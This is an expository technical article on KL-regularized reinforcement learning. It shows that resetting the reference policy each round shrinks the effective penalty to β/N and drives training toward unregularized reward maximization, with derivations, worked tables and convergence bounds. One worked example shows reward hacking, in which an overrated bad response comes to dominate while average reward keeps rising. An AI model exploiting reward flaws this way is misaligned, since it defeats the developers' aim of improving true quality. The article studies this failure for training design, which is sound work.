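# Why repeated KL trust-region steps converge to unregularized reward maximization

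## KL penalties and the difference between a fixed and a reset reference

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, with a program or a second model scoring the model's answers to prompts. Because the scores are imperfect and the training is noisy, most methods also penalize the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

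The reference in a KL penalty can be a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, or a recent copy that the developers periodically replace with the latest one. The formulas for the two schemes differ by only a subscript. But with a frozen reference, training settles on a compromise between reward and staying close to the original model, whereas with repeated resets it approaches the policy that would maximize reward without the penalty.

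### Policies, rewards and KL divergence

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses, given a prompt. For a language model, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes the complete response y after the prompt x. In robotics or games, states replace prompts and actions replace responses. The base policy, π_0, is the policy before the first round of reinforcement learning, such as a language model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A reward function r(x,y) assigns each response a number, and the expected reward J(π) is the average reward over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from π. A greedy policy maximizes J(π) by putting all its probability on the highest-reward responses to each prompt.

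The KL divergence between distributions P and Q is the average, under P, of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose the base policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time and incorrectly 80% of the time, and a new policy is right half the time. Then KL(new‖base) is 0.5·log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.2·log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.193 nats. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people in the field say "KL distance" anyway because it is easier.

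The argument below relies mainly on two properties of the KL divergence KL(P‖Q). First, it is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. (Since log u ≤ u − 1, the average under P of log(Q/P), which is −KL(P‖Q), is at most the average of Q/P − 1, which is at most zero.) Second, it is infinite if P gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under Q.

### The exact solution of one round

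One round of training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and β is the penalty coefficient. A larger β means a smaller step. (Many papers write 1/η for β.) The KL term averages over prompts just as J does, so if the policy can be any distribution at all, each prompt is a separate problem and x can drop out of the notation.

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Since r(y) = β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term:

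J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = −β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and let q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Writing the bracket as Z · q(y) gives

J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second lowers the objective unless π = q. So q is the unique maximizer.

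This q is the exponential tilt of the reference policy, obtained by multiplying every probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that they sum to one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) calls this result classical and states it in the same form, with the objective as a constant minus β times a divergence. An imperfect solution therefore falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt.

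In the example, a right answer earns reward 1 and a wrong one earns 0, with β = 1 and the base policy as the reference. The tilt multiplies the right answer's probability of 0.2 by e ≈ 2.718 and leaves the 0.8 for a wrong answer unchanged. After rescaling, the right answer has probability 0.4046.

| Policy: chance of a right answer | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Reward minus penalty |
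|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 40.46% (the tilt) | 0.4046 | 0.1092 | 0.2954 |
| 50% | 0.5000 | 0.2231 | 0.2769 |
| 100% (greedy) | 1.0000 | 1.6094 | −0.6094 |

The 50% policy falls short of the tilt by 0.0185, which is exactly its KL divergence from the tilt.

Each round multiplies the odds of one response against another by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. In this example, the odds of a right answer go from 1:4 to e:4. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the result. The tilted policy approaches the reference as β grows and a greedy policy as β shrinks toward zero, but a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

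### A penalty in the goal and a penalty on the step

That derivation does not depend on where π_ref came from. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the previous policy, the supervised model and other priors as possible choices. Lambert describes a static reference as the common choice but allows for an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning run. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label "KL-regularized" whether a method keeps its reference fixed or resets it, and this choice makes a large difference.

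If the base policy stays the reference permanently, the policy in the example that is right 40% of the time is the optimum, not an intermediate step. Even a perfect optimizer with unlimited time would stop there, because the penalty is part of the objective and changes which policy is best.

Developers have good reason to keep the policy close to the initial one, because the reward in language-model training is usually a proxy, such as a reward model that imitates human judgments of the initial model's responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty toward the initial policy as the most common way to keep such a proxy accurate. A policy that stays nearby has less room for reward hacking, or exploiting the proxy's errors. The paper adds that the penalty also limits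 how much the policy can learn.

The severity of that limit depends on the rewards. In the two-answer example, β has to fall from 1 to about 0.17 to reach 99% right answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes harder problems, in which a penalty toward the base policy has to shrink in proportion to the shortfall in reward one will accept. By then the penalty is too weak to keep the policy from drifting away during training, which was much of the reason for using it.

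With a reference reset, the newly trained policy becomes the reference for the next round. In the example, the second round raises the share of right answers from 40.5% to 64.9%, and the third raises it to 83.4%. The policy no longer stops at the 40% compromise, even though β is the same in every round. A formula in Huang and colleagues implies that N exact rounds with coefficient β end at the same policy as a single round with coefficient β/N.

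The penalty leaves the goal alone in this scheme because KL(π‖π_t) is zero at π = π_t. Standing still is free. The winner of a round must therefore do at least as well as standing still, after paying its penalty:

J(π_{t+1}) ≥ J(π_t) + β · KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

Each step that changes the policy raises the unpenalized expected reward. If every step is solved exactly, the policy stops changing only when all responses that still have positive probability have the same reward, because otherwise reweighting by reward changes their relative probabilities again.

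When the reference changes at every iteration, each step improves a different regularized objective, so no single penalized objective governs the whole sequence. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) notes this for a standard control problem, steering a linear system at minimal quadratic cost. It also shows that if the current policy serves as the next reference, the random variation that the controller adds to its actions to learn about the system dies out. A permanent penalty toward a fixed stochastic policy would preserve some of that variation.

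Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences, often restrains the policy with both a fixed and a reset reference in the same run. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) distinguishes their roles. The frozen reference anchors the model to its initial version, while the policy that generated the current batch of responses defines the local step. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) blurs this distinction. It says the penalty toward the supervised model keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, but also loosely calls it a trust-region penalty. A penalty toward a frozen model penalizes the policy's total change since the start of training, whereas a trust region in the original sense is a neighborhood of the current policy and moves with it.

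Resetting the reference also differs from resetting the trained policy itself to an earlier one. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) describes a method that periodically resets the policy to a running average of its own weights, then resets that average to the initial model.

### Why trust regions exist

The idea of limiting each step comes from sequential problems, where each action affects which states come next. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the current policy's average behavior in that state. Averaging the advantages of a candidate policy's actions over the states that the current policy visits gives an estimate of the improvement without running the candidate. This estimate can be inaccurate because the candidate will visit other states. *Safe Policy Iteration* states that the values of one policy predict the performance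 of another when both lead to similar distributions of states, which similar policies guarantee.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed that performance can drop without such a condition. If the estimated value of each state is off by at most ε and a learner switches to whatever action looks best, performance can drop by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor that weights later rewards less. At γ = 0.99, that is 198 times the original error. They proposed instead mixing a small share α of the policy that looks best into the current one. The estimated gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible damage from visiting unfamiliar states grows roughly with α², so a small enough α always helps if the estimated gain is positive.

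The steps guaranteed to improve the policy are very small. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average advantage of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives α = 0.00025. The new policy then follows the supposedly better policy in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the argument from mixtures to arbitrary policies. It proved that the true expected reward of a new policy is at least the estimate minus a coefficient C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. This lower bound equals the true reward at the old policy, so maximizing it cannot lower the true reward. Repeating the procedure therefore never makes the policy worse.

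Here too, the coefficient C that the theory prescribes is far too large to use in practice. It is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the largest advantage, or about 39,600 times that advantage at γ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues observed that such a coefficient would make the steps very small, and replaced the penalty with a hard limit δ on the KL divergence between consecutive policies, averaged over the visited states. Their practical algorithm measures KL(old‖new), the reverse of the order in the penalty above. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) describes both orders as options for PPO, a popular, simpler successor to TRPO, and notes that theorists have mostly studied KL(new‖old).

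The most common version of PPO has no KL penalty on the step. It computes the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes in the favorable direction once that ratio leaves a set interval. Rane and colleagues stress that this clipping puts no hard bound on the KL divergence.

When a language model gives one complete response and receives one reward, the original concern about unfamiliar states does not apply, at least at the level of whole responses, because J(π) is a sum of probabilities times rewards and the policy does not affect which prompts arrive. There is still a reason to keep the new policy close to the recent policy that generated the training batch, because the more the two differ, the more the update depends on a few heavily weighted samples. Huang and colleagues show that large ratios between the two policies amplify the noise in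 the gradient. Zhang follows this reasoning to its conclusion and centers the penalty on whichever policy generated the data, even if that policy is several updates old.

A round with a reset reference is a step of mirror descent, a method already known in optimization theory that trades linear gain against a divergence from the current point. Here the gain is J(π) and the divergence is KL(π‖π_t). Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) made this connection for TRPO in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They studied the version with a penalty instead of a hard limit, which some later papers call "exact TRPO", according to *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021). Its update is also an exponential tilt of the latest policy, with advantages in place of rewards. Neu and colleagues showed that this version is identical to a 2009 algorithm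 with known guarantees, and concluded that it converges to the optimal policy. This is much stronger than Schulman and colleagues' proof that the policy never gets worse, since such a sequence can still stall at a mediocre policy.

A small experiment compared fixed and moving references in a grid world with rewards of 5, 50 and 200 at increasing distances from the start. A method with a fixed coefficient and a fixed reference (a policy choosing moves uniformly at random) never found the optimal route at any coefficient tested. Methods that moved the reference found it occasionally, at intermediate coefficients. When the penalty was very weak, the methods settled on the reward of 50 too early. The fixed reference failed in the way the algebra suggests, but this is one toy problem in which the learner also had to discover the map, and a random policy is a much worse reference than a competent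 language model.

Kakade and Langford, and later Schulman and colleagues, kept each step small so that the estimate used to choose it would stay accurate. They measured each step from the current policy, not from π_0. A training run may take hundreds of such steps, so keeping each one small does not ensure that the final policy stays close to π_0.

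## How each reset shrinks the effective penalty coefficient

If every round is solved exactly, we can calculate how far a run with reference resets will move the policy. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by a factor that depends only on its reward, and these factors accumulate across rounds.

### Many rounds equal one round with a smaller coefficient

Let π_t be the policy after t rounds. The next round uses π_t as its reference, so its exact solution is the exponential tilt of π_t:

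π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / c_t

where the constant c_t makes the probabilities sum to one. After N rounds, the policy is

π_N(y) = π_0(y) · exp(N·r(y)/β) / Z_N

where Z_N is again a rescaling constant. The proof is by induction. At N = 0 the formula reduces to π_0. If it holds after t rounds, the next tilt multiplies exp(t·r(y)/β) by exp(r(y)/β), which gives exp((t+1)·r(y)/β), and the constants Z_t and c_t merge into Z_{t+1}. The formula therefore also holds after t + 1 rounds, and so for every N.

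A single round from π_0 with coefficient β/N multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/(β/N)) = exp(N·r(y)/β). This gives the same policy as N rounds with coefficient β and a reset after each, so the effective coefficient after N rounds is β/N.

Huang and colleagues prove the formula by this induction in their Lemma B.7. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state the equivalence with β/N directly in Theorem 11 of *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) They call the underlying identity standard, and it is a basic property of mirror descent with a KL penalty.

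In the earlier two-answer example, a single round needed a coefficient of 0.17 to reach 99% right answers. Six rounds with β = 1 have about the same effective coefficient, 1/6, and also reach 99%.

It may seem odd that the penalty toward π_0 disappears when every policy in the sequence descends from π_0. In fact it doesn't disappear. The formula for π_t gives log π_t(y) = log π_0(y) + t·r(y)/β − log Z_t. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

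KL(π‖π_t) = KL(π‖π_0) − (t/β)·J(π) + constant

and the objective of the next round becomes

J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_t) = (t+1)·J(π) − β·KL(π‖π_0) + constant

Round t + 1 is therefore equivalent to optimizing with a KL penalty around the base policy, using the original β but counting the reward t + 1 times. This happens because previous rounds have already shifted the reference policy toward high reward, so the penalty for moving away from it acts partly as a bonus for high reward.

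### The number of rounds is part of the regularization

The final policy depends on N and β only through the ratio N/β. Six rounds with β = 0.5, twelve rounds with β = 1 and sixty rounds with β = 5 all produce the same policy. If a developer doubles β to be more careful, then doubles the number of rounds because training has become slow, the final policy doesn't change.

Each extra round weakens the effective penalty, so stopping at round N is a choice of regularization strength. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, train models to solve math problems in several rounds, then keep the model from the round that does best on held-out problems. If the reference resets every round, this selection also implicitly sets the effective coefficient.

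For a given β, the effective coefficient can only be β, β/2, β/3 and so on, so a larger β allows finer control over where to stop. Shu and colleagues show that rounding to the nearest whole number of rounds changes the log-probability of any response by at most Δr/(2β), where Δr is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rounding error can be as large as 1 nat at β = 0.5, a factor of 2.7 in probability. At β = 5 it is at most 0.1 nats, or about 10%.

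β and N also matter separately when the rounds are hard to solve. A larger β puts the target of each round closer to its starting point, and Huang and colleagues show that this makes the individual optimization problems easier, at the cost of proportionally more rounds. This is a good reason to prefer many small steps, but it concerns how reliably training reaches a given policy. It does not make that policy any closer to π_0.

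### An example with an overrated response

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. The reward is accurate for three of them but highest for the fourth, a bad response that the base policy almost never produces.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good answer | 0.279 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overrated bad text | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0 |
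| Poor answer | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.5, each round multiplies the weight of the ordinary answer by e ≈ 2.72, that of the good answer by e^1.6 ≈ 4.95 and that of the bad text by e² ≈ 7.39. The weight of the poor answer does not change. Rescaling then gives the following probabilities, with the poor answer making up the small remainder:

| Rounds | Effective coefficient | Ordinary answer | Good answer | Bad text | Average reward | Average true quality |
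|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 70.0% | 27.9% | 0.1% | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 57.5% | 41.7% | 0.2% | 0.623 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 10.8% | 86.8% | 2.3% | 0.772 | 0.749 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 6.2% | 90.2% | 3.6% | 0.789 | 0.753 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.5% | 83.2% | 16.3% | 0.831 | 0.668 |
| 15 | 0.033 | <0.1% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 0.918 | 0.327 |
| 20 | 0.025 | <0.1% | 8.6% | 91.4% | 0.983 | 0.068 |

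Resetting the reference each round raises the probability of the bad text from 0.2% after one round to 91% after 20 rounds, whereas with a fixed reference and the same β it would stay at 0.2%.

For the first few rounds, training works as intended. Probability moves from the ordinary answer to the good one, and average true quality rises from 0.573 to a peak of 0.753 at round 6. The bad text's probability grows faster than the good answer's from the start, but the bad text starts out 279 times less likely. Each round multiplies its odds against the good answer by e^0.4, or about 1.49, so the two become equally likely after just over 14 rounds. By round 12, average true quality is already lower than it was before training.

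This can't be detected from the average reward, since exact rounds never lower it. Shu and colleagues calculate that, for policies proportional to π_0·exp(a·r) with a = N/β, the derivative of the average reward with respect to a is the variance of the reward under the current policy.

The same calculation for true quality gives its covariance with the reward, which can be positive or negative. In the example, the covariance starts positive and turns negative just before round 6. Checking the reward in advance would not have helped much, because its correlation with true quality is 0.98 under the base policy, where the bad text is too rare to affect it. Average reward is always highest in the last round, so identifying round 6 as the best requires a separate measure of quality.

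Huang and colleagues prove that, with resets, exact rounds never reduce the probability of the highest-reward responses. This protects rare correct answers when the reward is right, but here the highest-reward response is the bad text, so the result protects that text instead.

Fresh sampling has a similar effect. Suppose training can score 200 responses. The bad text has an 18% chance of appearing at least once if all of them come from the base policy, and a 99.9% chance if 20 come from the base policy and 20 from each of the next nine policies on the exact path. Shu and colleagues prove more generally that refreshing the samples this way makes training more likely to encounter the highest-reward responses, provided that the base policy can produce them. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for rare correct solutions to a math problem, but it also makes training better at finding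 flaws in the reward.

This objection to resets applies only when the reward is inaccurate. If the bad text had received its true score of 0, average quality would equal average reward and would rise in every round.

### Unequal coefficients and changing rewards

Developers may change β during a run. The induction still works, except that round t now contributes r/β_t to the exponent. The effective coefficient becomes

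1 / (1/β_1 + 1/β_2 + … + 1/β_N)

which is always smaller than the smallest coefficient in the run if there is more than one round. For example, coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 combine to 1/7, or about 0.14, and their order makes no difference.

Raising β over time can stop the drift only if β rises fast enough. If it starts at 0.5 and doubles every round, the sum of the reciprocals never exceeds 4, so the effective coefficient stays above 0.25. In the four-response example, the bad text would then never exceed 0.5%. If β instead grows in proportion to the round number, the sum has no upper limit and the effective coefficient falls toward zero, though after 100 rounds it is still about 19% of the initial β.

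The reward may change as well, for instance because developers retrain the reward model between rounds. If round t uses the reward r_t and β is constant, then

π_N(y) = π_0(y) · exp( (r_1(y) + … + r_N(y)) / β ) / Z_N

This is the policy that a single round would produce with the average of the N rewards and coefficient β/N.

Errors that are independent across rounds partly average out. Suppose one response is truly better than another by 0.1, but the measured difference in each round has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single round then shifts the odds toward the worse response 37% of the time. After 25 rounds, the true differences add up to 2.5 and the independent errors have a combined standard deviation of 1.5, so the chance that the odds have shifted toward the worse response falls to about 5%. The total error in the exponent grows in proportion to √N,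 more slowly than the total true difference, which grows in proportion to N.

A consistent error grows as fast as the signal. If the measurement also understates the better response by 0.2 in every round, the average measured difference is −0.1, and more rounds make the policy favor the worse response more strongly. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score each time, so all of its errors are consistent. Retraining it on new labels can make some errors independent, but not those caused by a bias all the labelers share.

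Because the policy depends on the sum of rewards over all rounds, an error in the reward still affects the policy after developers correct it, until later rewards outweigh the earlier ones. If they find the bad text after round 10 and set its reward to 0, its probability drops from 16.3% to 3.8% in the next round and to 0.8% in the one after. If they find it after round 20, they need five more rounds to bring it below 1%.

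In sequential problems such as games, the reward normally changes from round to round. The Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state, takes the place of the reward, and the learner re-estimates it each round. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the log-probabilities under repeated KL steps are a weighted sum of all past Q-functions. A method without regularization would choose its action from the latest estimate alone and be exposed to all of that estimate's errors.

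Implementing the exact sum would require keeping every past Q-function in memory. Davey and colleagues keep only a fixed number of recent ones. On a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as they kept more and eventually came close to that of the exact sum. Most other methods train a single policy network to approximate the sum, which introduces errors of its own.

### Losses without an explicit KL term

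Some training methods for language models have neither an explicit reward nor a KL term. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. It is based on the tilt formula, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

The constant Z is unknown, but it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. DPO also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y_w to y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It then minimizes the average over all pairs of

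−log σ( β · log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β · log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

where y_w is the preferred response. If the preferences follow the model and the data cover all responses, the minimizer is the exponential tilt of π_ref. The reference inside the logarithms therefore determines the target, just as the KL penalty did.

If π_ref stays fixed at π_0, every round has the same target, and new preference data only help to estimate it more accurately. Resetting π_ref to the latest policy instead adds another (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β to the log-odds of y_w over y_l each round. Xiong and colleagues give one algorithm with both options, and state that fixing the reference optimizes the KL-regularized objective while resetting it optimizes the reward itself. They expect a fixed reference to preserve more of a model's other skills and a reset one to do better on the training task.

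Their models alternate between reasoning and running Python code, so the logarithms become sums over the model's own turns and exclude the interpreter's output. They show that this is correct only when the model's code fully determines that output. Otherwise, the loss attributes random variation in the output to the model's choices.

They label their training pairs by checking the final answer, so the correct solution always wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, it would win only 73% of the time. Because it always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes incorrect solutions less likely relative to correct ones, and it has no minimum at any finite log-ratio. Even a single round with a fixed reference would push the policy toward giving only correct solutions if optimization continued indefinitely. In practice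 the rounds are short (their best models usually appeared after 150 to 600 training steps), and stopping early helps limit how far the policy moves from the reference, which is the role of β in the theory.

A developer can also reset the reference by accident. One way to carry out a round is to sample responses from the reference policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and fine-tune the model on the weighted responses. Shu and colleagues show that the target of this procedure is the sampling policy multiplied by the weights. If the developer starts sampling from the latest policy and keeps the same weights, the target becomes the latest policy multiplied by exp(r/β), which is also the target after a reference reset. The code has no KL term that would show this change. To keep π_0 as the reference, the developer has to multiply each weight by π_0(y) divided by the probability of y under the policy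 that produced it.

### Keeping some weight on the base policy

The result depends on the previous policy entering each update with an exponent of exactly 1. Suppose each round also has a permanent penalty toward π_0 with coefficient λ, alongside the penalty toward the previous policy with coefficient β. The exact solution for each update is then π_t^w · π_0^(1−w) · exp(r/(β+λ)), rescaled, where w = β/(β+λ) is less than 1. Each round multiplies the accumulated exponent by w before adding r/(β+λ). These contributions form a geometric series, so the exponent after N rounds is r·(1 − w^N)/λ instead of r·N/β. The effective coefficient is λ/(1 − w^N), which approaches λ and never falls below it. In the four-response example, λ = 0.1 would never let the policy move past the five-round row of the table, where the bad text is at 2.3%. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) use an update of this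 form for whole conversations in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* and prove that, with a fixed reward, it converges to the optimum of the regularized objective.

The limit does not depend on β, which affects only how many rounds it takes to reach it. In their practical implementation, Lang and colleagues keep the penalty toward the fixed reference but drop the one toward the previous policy, which in the exact theory leaves the final policy unchanged. Dropping the penalty toward the fixed reference instead would remove the limit.

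An exponent below 1 discounts old measurements along with old errors, which is a drawback when the rewards are noisy. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, w is 0.83 and the policy averages over roughly the last six rounds, however long the run. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in sequential problems, using an entropy bonus that acts as a permanent penalty toward choosing actions uniformly at random. In its analysis, the accumulated sampling error is roughly proportional to √(1 − w), so it shrinks as w approaches 1. The paper proves that with w close to 1, the method needs close to the minimum number of samples to find a policy of a given high accuracy. These errors come from random sampling and average out over time. A frozen reward model's errors are consistent, so averaging over more rounds doesn't reduce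 them, but the lower limit on the effective coefficient keeps them from growing indefinitely.

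## How fast the policy approaches the greedy reward maximizer

As the number of rounds N grows, the effective coefficient β/N goes to zero and the exact policy approaches a greedy one. How many rounds this takes depends on how likely the best responses were under π_0 and on how much higher their reward is than that of the alternatives. "Best" and "optimal" refer only to the training reward, so in the four-response example the optimal response is the overrated bad text.

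### An identity for the probability of an optimal response

Fix a prompt. Let r* be the highest reward among the responses that π_0 can produce, and let p_t be the total probability that π_t gives to responses with that reward. A round multiplies the probability of each of them by exp(r*/β)/c_t, so

log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = r*/β − log c_t

The constant c_t also appears in the KL divergence of the step. For any response, log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) equals r(y)/β − log c_t, and averaging this under π_{t+1} gives

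KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) = J(π_{t+1})/β − log c_t

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes c_t:

log(p_{t+1}/p_t) = (r* − J(π_{t+1}))/β + KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so p_t never falls. If the average reward is still ε short of r* after a round, that round has multiplied p_t by at least exp(ε/β). p_t can't keep growing like this for long, because a probability can't exceed one.

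To turn this into a rate, add up the identity over N rounds. The left side becomes log(p_N/p_0), which is at most log(1/p_0). On the right, drop the KL terms, which only help. The reward never falls, so the last shortfall is the smallest of the N, and N times the last shortfall is at most their sum. Therefore

r* − J(π_N) ≤ β·log(1/p_0)/N

This is Theorem B.3 of Huang and colleagues, and the proof is theirs.

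Besides the effective coefficient β/N, the bound contains log(1/p_0), which measures how rare the optimal responses were at the start. This term grows slowly as they become rarer, from 6.9 at one in a thousand to 13.8 at one in a million. However, the bound assumes that every round is solved exactly. Finding a one-in-a-million response by sampling from the base policy takes a million draws on average, and the logarithm doesn't account for that sampling.

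With many prompts, the bound uses the average of log(1/p_0) over prompts. Huang and colleagues also give a simpler version that uses the logarithm of the average of 1/p_0, which can be much looser. Suppose p_0 is 0.5 on 99% of the prompts and e^−200 on the rest. The average logarithm is then about 2.7, while the logarithm of the average is about 195.

There is also a shortcut. N rounds from π_0 equal a single round with coefficient β/N, and the identity applies to that single round too:

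log(p_N/p_0) = N·(r* − J(π_N))/β + KL(π_N‖π_0)

This equation gives the same bound without relying on rising reward, and we can check it on the four-response example. After 10 rounds, the probability of the bad text has grown from 0.1% to 16.3%, and the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 5.09. This is the sum of the shortfall term, 3.38, and the divergence from the base policy, 1.71.

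The single-round view also gives guarantees for targets below the maximum. Take any set of responses with total base probability q, each with reward at least r_q. The base policy conditioned on that set earns at least r_q and has divergence log(1/q) from π_0. Since π_N does at least as well on the objective with coefficient β/N,

r_q − J(π_N) ≤ β·log(1/q)/N

In the example, the good answer and the bad text have a combined base probability of 0.28, and each has a reward of at least 0.8. The bound based on both guarantees an average reward of at least 0.67 after five rounds, whereas the bound based on the bad text alone guarantees only 0.31. The actual average reward is 0.77.

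### Why the reward keeps rising

The derivative of the average reward in a = N/β is the variance of the reward, as Shu and colleagues calculated. To see why, differentiate the logarithm of π_a(y) = π_0(y)·exp(a·r(y))/Z_a. The result is r(y) − J(π_a), because the derivative of log Z_a is the average reward. Hence

dJ/da = Σ_y π_a(y)·(r(y) − J(π_a))·r(y) = Var(r)

where the variance is taken under π_a. It is positive unless every response with positive probability has the same reward. In the four-response example the variance under π_0 is 0.0249, and one round at β = 0.5 raises a by 2, which predicts a gain of 0.050. The actual gain is 0.049.

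When rewards are only 0 or 1, the variance is J(1 − J), which makes the reward curve S-shaped. If correct answers start out very rare, the curve stays almost flat for many rounds, even though the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each round.

Over a whole round, the gain has an exact form as well. The reverse divergence KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) is log c_t − J(π_t)/β, and adding it to the forward one gives

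J(π_{t+1}) − J(π_t) = β·[ KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) + KL(π_t‖π_{t+1}) ]

This is stronger than the earlier guarantee, which included only the first of the two divergences. In the opening two-answer example, the first round raised the reward by 0.2046, which is the sum of the two divergences, 0.1092 and 0.0954.

### Which greedy policy it approaches

There can be many greedy policies, since any way of dividing the probability among tied optimal responses earns r*. Multiplying all weights by exp(−N·r*/β) shows which one the sequence approaches:

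π_N(y) ∝ π_0(y)·exp( −N·(r* − r(y))/β )

The exponential is 1 in every round for optimal responses and goes to zero for all others, so the limit, π_∞, is the base policy conditioned on the optimal responses. If one correct proof is ten times as likely as another under π_0 and both earn r*, it remains ten times as likely in every round and in the limit. A response with zero probability under π_0 never appears.

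Among all greedy policies, π_∞ is the closest to the base policy π_0 in KL divergence. The divergence of any greedy policy π from π_0 is log(1/p_0) + KL(π‖π_∞), which is smallest at π = π_∞. So the base policy affects the limit only by determining which greedy policy it is. The formula also shows that log(1/p_0) is the KL divergence of π_∞ from π_0.

With a checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others, π_∞ is the distribution you would get by sampling from the base model until an answer passes. Exact rounds would then preserve all of the base model's variety among correct answers. But even small differences in reward between correct answers compound over rounds. If a small length penalty makes one correct answer worth 0.001 less than another, a single round at β = 0.05 changes their odds by only 2%, but 230 rounds change them a hundredfold.

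### A faster bound when the best reward has a clear lead

Let Δ be the gap between r* and the next-highest reward. Each round multiplies the odds of a suboptimal response against an optimal one by exp(−(r* − r(y))/β), which is at most exp(−Δ/β). Adding up all suboptimal responses gives

(1 − p_N)/p_N ≤ ((1 − p_0)/p_0) · exp(−N·Δ/β)

Shu and colleagues prove the same bound for any set of responses whose rewards all exceed those of all other responses by a fixed margin, so it also applies to sets that include good but suboptimal responses. The bound holds with equality when there are only two reward levels.

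In the four-response example, Δ is 0.2 and the odds against the bad text eventually shrink by a factor of e^−0.4, or 0.67, per round. The bound guarantees 99% on the bad text by round 29. It actually gets there in round 26, because 70% of the base probability was on the ordinary answer, which loses ground faster than the bound assumes. The next table compares the shortfall r* − J(π_N) with the two bounds. (The gap bound limits the probability of missing the top response, and a miss costs at most 1 here.)

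| Rounds | Actual shortfall | 1/N bound | Gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.228 | 0.691 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.345 | 0.948 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.173 | 0.251 |
| 26 | 0.0017 | 0.133 | 0.030 |
| 40 | 0.000006 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |

The gap bound is weaker than the 1/N bound until round 21 and much stronger after that. With finitely many responses, there is always some gap, so convergence is eventually exponential. The 1/N bound is still useful because it doesn't depend on the gap, which may be tiny.

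### When the optimum is very remote

Solving the gap bound for N gives the number of rounds that guarantee 99% on optimal responses:

N = (β/Δ) · ( log((1 − p_0)/p_0) + log 99 )

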